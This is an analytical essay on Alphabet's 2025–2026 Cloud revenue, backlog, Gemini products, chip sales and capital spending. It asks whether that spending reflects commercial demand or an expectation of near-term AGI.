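Google Cloud rents out computing capacity and sells software to businesses. Its backlog is contracted revenue that Alphabet has not yet recognised. The table draws on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and its April and July 2026 calls. The latest revenue figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and the latest backlog figure comes from 王's *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (2026).

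| Quarter | Cloud revenue ($ billion) | Growth on a year earlier | Backlog ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 15.2 | 34% | 155 |
| Q1 2026 | 20.0 | 63% | 462 |
| Q2 2026 | 24.8 | 82% | 514 |
| Q3 2026 | 30.7 | 103% | 561 |

If Google earns half of the latest backlog over two years, it would bring in about $280 billion. Cloud would bring in about $246 billion over the same period at its current rate. Existing contracts alone could therefore keep Cloud's revenue above today's level, as long as Google can deliver the capacity.

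Cloud is also profitable. Its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, although depreciation on the new data centres will reduce later profits. Cloud produced about 60% of Alphabet's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026.

Competition gives Alphabet another reason to build quickly. 王 puts the quarterly revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, at about $33.2 billion, up 48%. Google Cloud is smaller but growing twice as fast, though the comparison is rough because Google's figure includes its Workspace office software.

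The timing supports the customer explanation less well. When Alphabet announced in February that it planned to double its spending in 2026, most of the rise in the backlog had not yet happened. It later said that the backlog had nearly doubled in the first quarter, which implies a little over $231 billion at the end of 2025, less than half of today's total. Alphabet's managers probably knew about large deals still under negotiation, but they were relying partly on a forecast of demand.

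### Orders from other AI developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with Google DeepMind, has agreed to spend $200 billion with Google Cloud over five years, according to Reuters' *Anthropic commits to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips* (2026). Reuters was citing a report by The Information, which relied on one unnamed person. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* adds that the deal covers five gigawatts of server capacity and starts in 2027, and that the companies announced it without giving a dollar figure.

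The Information calculated that Anthropic made up more than 40% of the $462 billion backlog. If that figure included the whole contract, the contract also accounted for more than 85% of the quarter's increase. But The Standard's *Anthropic commits to spending US$200 billion on Google's cloud and chips* says that Anthropic signed in April, while the backlog figure was for the end of March, so some of the contract may have entered the backlog later. Anthropic's share of the October backlog would be about 36%.

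Alphabet says that most of the backlog comes from typical cloud contracts with a broad mix of customers. Those contracts may include some with AI developers that rent servers, and Alphabet does not publish a total for AI developers, so their share of the backlog is unclear. Anthropic is one such customer, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, also named Ineffable Intelligence as a laboratory using Google's infrastructure.

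Some of the money that customers spend with Alphabet may also come from Alphabet itself. The Standard reports that Alphabet is investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, equal to a fifth of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Rijo reports that Alphabet's company-wide backlog of $567.7 billion includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

These orders make it harder to separate spending on AGI from spending on customers. Anthropic sells its models to businesses, so it may need the capacity for ordinary work. But if its investors are paying for the capacity because they expect AGI, part of the demand for Google's computing depends on that expectation. Alphabet can still profit without sharing the expectations of Anthropic and its investors, provided Anthropic pays its bills.

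### Gemini in Search and advertising

Google uses Gemini in two main features of Search. AI Overviews puts a short AI-written answer on the results page, and AI Mode lets people ask longer questions and follow up on the answers, as they would with a chatbot. By July 2026, more than a billion people were using AI Mode each month.

Both features could protect revenue without AGI. Someone who gets a good answer from Google has less reason to open ChatGPT, and Google can show them an ad. Gemini also helps Google work out what people want from long, unusual searches that it previously struggled to match with ads. On Alphabet's April 2026 call, an analyst said Google had historically shown ads on about 20% of searches, and Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, thought AI could raise that share.

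Schindler said in July that advertisers using Google's AI-powered campaigns got 15% more sales or other valuable results on average, for a similar return on their spending. This is Google's own figure, and advertisers who adopt new tools early may differ from other advertisers. But even a small improvement is worth a lot to a business with $63 billion in quarterly revenue.

Google also has to control the cost of AI answers, which use more computing power than a list of links. It cut the cost of core AI responses by more than 30% after moving AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. Cutting these costs has an obvious commercial purpose, although it also frees up computing capacity for research.

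### The slowdown in Search

Search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) reported that Schindler named AI Mode as one reason for the latest slowdown, because it earns less per query than ordinary Search. He also pointed to exchange rates and changes in advertisers' spending. Ashkenazi had warned in July that the year-over-year comparison would get harder, since Search revenue growth had begun to speed up in the third quarter of 2025.

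According to Google figures reported by Rijo, paid clicks on ads rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price per click rose 4%, for combined growth of about 12%. Over the first nine months, clicks rose 11% and the price also rose 4%. Growth therefore slowed because clicks rose more slowly, while prices kept rising at the same rate.

Pichai said searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). But the extra searches were producing fewer paid clicks than before. This fits Schindler's explanation, although the click figures also cover Gmail, Maps and Google Play.

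Schindler defended AI Mode by saying that most of its queries are ones people would not otherwise have made. Such queries add revenue even if they earn very little. AI Mode can reduce Search revenue only if some of its queries replace ordinary searches that would have earned more, which is possible because Schindler described only a "majority" of queries as additional. Google does not publish the numbers needed to measure this effect.

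The slowdown makes it more plausible that Google is acting defensively, because it is expanding a feature that currently earns less per query than the one beside it. A company might accept lower earnings per query if it feared losing those users altogether. The expansion is weaker evidence about AGI, since Google would face the same choice even if chatbots never became much more capable.

### The Gemini app and the question of ads

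The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July 2026 and reached a billion users by October. Google earns money from the app by selling subscriptions with more AI features. These subscriptions helped raise revenue from Google One, its storage and AI subscription, but Google does not report the app's revenue separately.

The Gemini app does not carry ads. In January 2026, just after OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that such plans were "tells" about how soon a company expected AGI. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), he raised a different objection, that rushing ads into an assistant could damage users' trust. He also suggested that OpenAI might need the revenue, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Still Not Coming To Gemini (Post ChatGPT Ads Announcement)* (2026).

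Google's business side sounded more open to ads three months later. When an analyst asked about the Gemini app in April, Schindler said that ad formats that worked in AI Mode would transfer successfully to the app. He added that ads had always helped products reach billions of people, but that Google was not rushing and had no plans to announce.

Google already sells ads beside answers that Gemini writes in Search, so by Hassabis's test it does not expect AGI soon either. Google has probably not put ads in the Gemini app yet because its Search ads bring in enough money to run a free chatbot, while OpenAI has no comparable business to pay for ChatGPT. The lack of ads in the Gemini app is therefore weak evidence of when Alphabet expects AGI.

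### Enterprise software and chip sales

Google sells Gemini to businesses through Gemini Enterprise, which lets them build agents that carry out tasks using their own data. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026), Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that a customer who builds an agent also buys computing power to run it, storage for its memory and a database for the information it needs. He said that customers who were using Gemini Enterprise a year earlier had more than quadrupled their spending.

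Businesses are also using Google's models heavily in their own software. Those models processed about 22 billion tokens, or pieces of text, per minute in July and nearly 32 billion in October. This is good evidence that customers have a use for new servers now. But higher use doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, because Google can raise the number of tokens by cutting prices.

Kurian said Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, including banks and AI laboratories, and that sales of complete TPU systems had contributed meaningfully to Cloud's growth in the third quarter. Google should receive most of the revenue from the agreements signed by July in 2027. Pichai has said that selling TPUs gives Google economies of scale, which help it invest in the next generation of chips.

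Alphabet has promised five gigawatts of computing capacity to Anthropic, a competing AI laboratory. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the AGI reading. If Alphabet expected that whichever company reached AGI first would gain a lasting lead, it would have a reason to keep its chips away from Anthropic.

Alphabet could believe in AGI and still have reasons to sell computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic could buy chips elsewhere, so refusing might not slow it down much. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic and would benefit if it succeeded. And Pichai says that Google DeepMind's own needs come first; if so, Google is selling capacity that the lab could do without. Alphabet would still have to think that helping a competitor was worth the risk.

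### Pichai's warning about irrational investment

In November 2025, three weeks after Alphabet raised its spending plan for the year to $91–93 billion, Pichai told the BBC that there were "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom. Investors feared a bubble at the time, and Alphabet's shares had doubled in seven months. Asked whether Google would be safe if the bubble burst, he said that no company would be immune, "including us" (*Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'*).

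Pichai also called the boom rational and compared it with the early internet. He said that companies clearly invested too much in the internet but that nobody now doubts it was profound, and he expected AI to be the same. He thought Google was in a better position than most because it owns everything from the chips to the models.

His warning was about investment cycles and does not imply a date for AGI. An industry can build more data centres than customers will pay for over the next three years even if AGI arrives in five, and it can build the right number without ever reaching AGI. Someone who firmly expected AGI by 2030 could still think that some companies were paying too much in 2025.

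Less than three months later, Alphabet announced that it would roughly double its spending. Pichai had already explained why a company might keep building despite the risk of a crash. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, he argued that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much, and that Google could use any excess equipment elsewhere in the business.

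A simple calculation shows what follows from this. Let *p* be the chance that demand will be high enough to use some extra capacity. Let *U* be the loss from not having the capacity if demand is high, and *O* the loss from having built it if demand is low. Building is the better choice when:

*p* × *U* > (1 − *p*) × *O*

This is the same as *p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*). If missing out would cost four times as much as overbuilding, Alphabet should build whenever the chance of high demand is above 20%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a company could spend heavily on an outcome it thought unlikely. The high demand could come entirely from ordinary customers.

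Pichai's argument has limits. He made it in 2024, when Alphabet's capital spending was about a quarter of what it plans for 2026. Overbuilding gets more expensive as the budget grows, especially now that Alphabet has started borrowing and selling shares to fund it. If other companies overbuilt at the same time, Alphabet would also find it harder to rent out its spare capacity.

Ashkenazi said on Alphabet's July 2026 call that the company aimed to invest as long as it saw an attractive return. Pichai said he had become "more bullish" over the past year. When an analyst asked whether rising costs would reduce the return on investments in 2027, he replied that Google could reflect them in its prices and that customers were renewing long-term deals.

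These answers support the commercial reading, but neither included an expected rate of return or the number of years of revenue used to calculate it. A long enough forecast could include profits from AGI, so "attractive returns" does not rule out the AGI reading.

### How long a server lasts

The life of a server offers another way to compare Alphabet's spending with Hassabis's forecasts. Alphabet usually depreciates servers over six years, so if it bought $6 billion of them at the end of 2025, it would record $1 billion of depreciation a year until the end of 2031.

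Hassabis was then forecasting AGI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Alphabet would already have written off $5 billion of these servers' cost if AGI arrived at the end of 2030, and all of it if AGI arrived in 2032 or later. On that forecast, Alphabet would have to earn back most of the cost from products it could sell before AGI.

But servers can also help bring about AGI. Researchers would need to train several generations of models and test many ideas before they reached it. A server that wears out in 2031 could do essential work for a system that arrives in 2033. Alphabet might then accept a poor return on the server itself because it expects a large profit from AGI later.

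The example also depends on the date of the forecast. By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in 2028–2029. A server that Alphabet bought at the end of 2026 would last until the end of 2032, so it could run AGI for paying customers for at least three years. The six-year lifespan is also only an accounting estimate. Alphabet might replace a server earlier if newer chips were much more efficient, or keep it longer if computing power stayed scarce.

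Data centre buildings usually last much longer than the servers inside them. Alphabet can replace the chips in a building several times, so a building it starts in 2026 could serve ordinary customers first and run AGI later.
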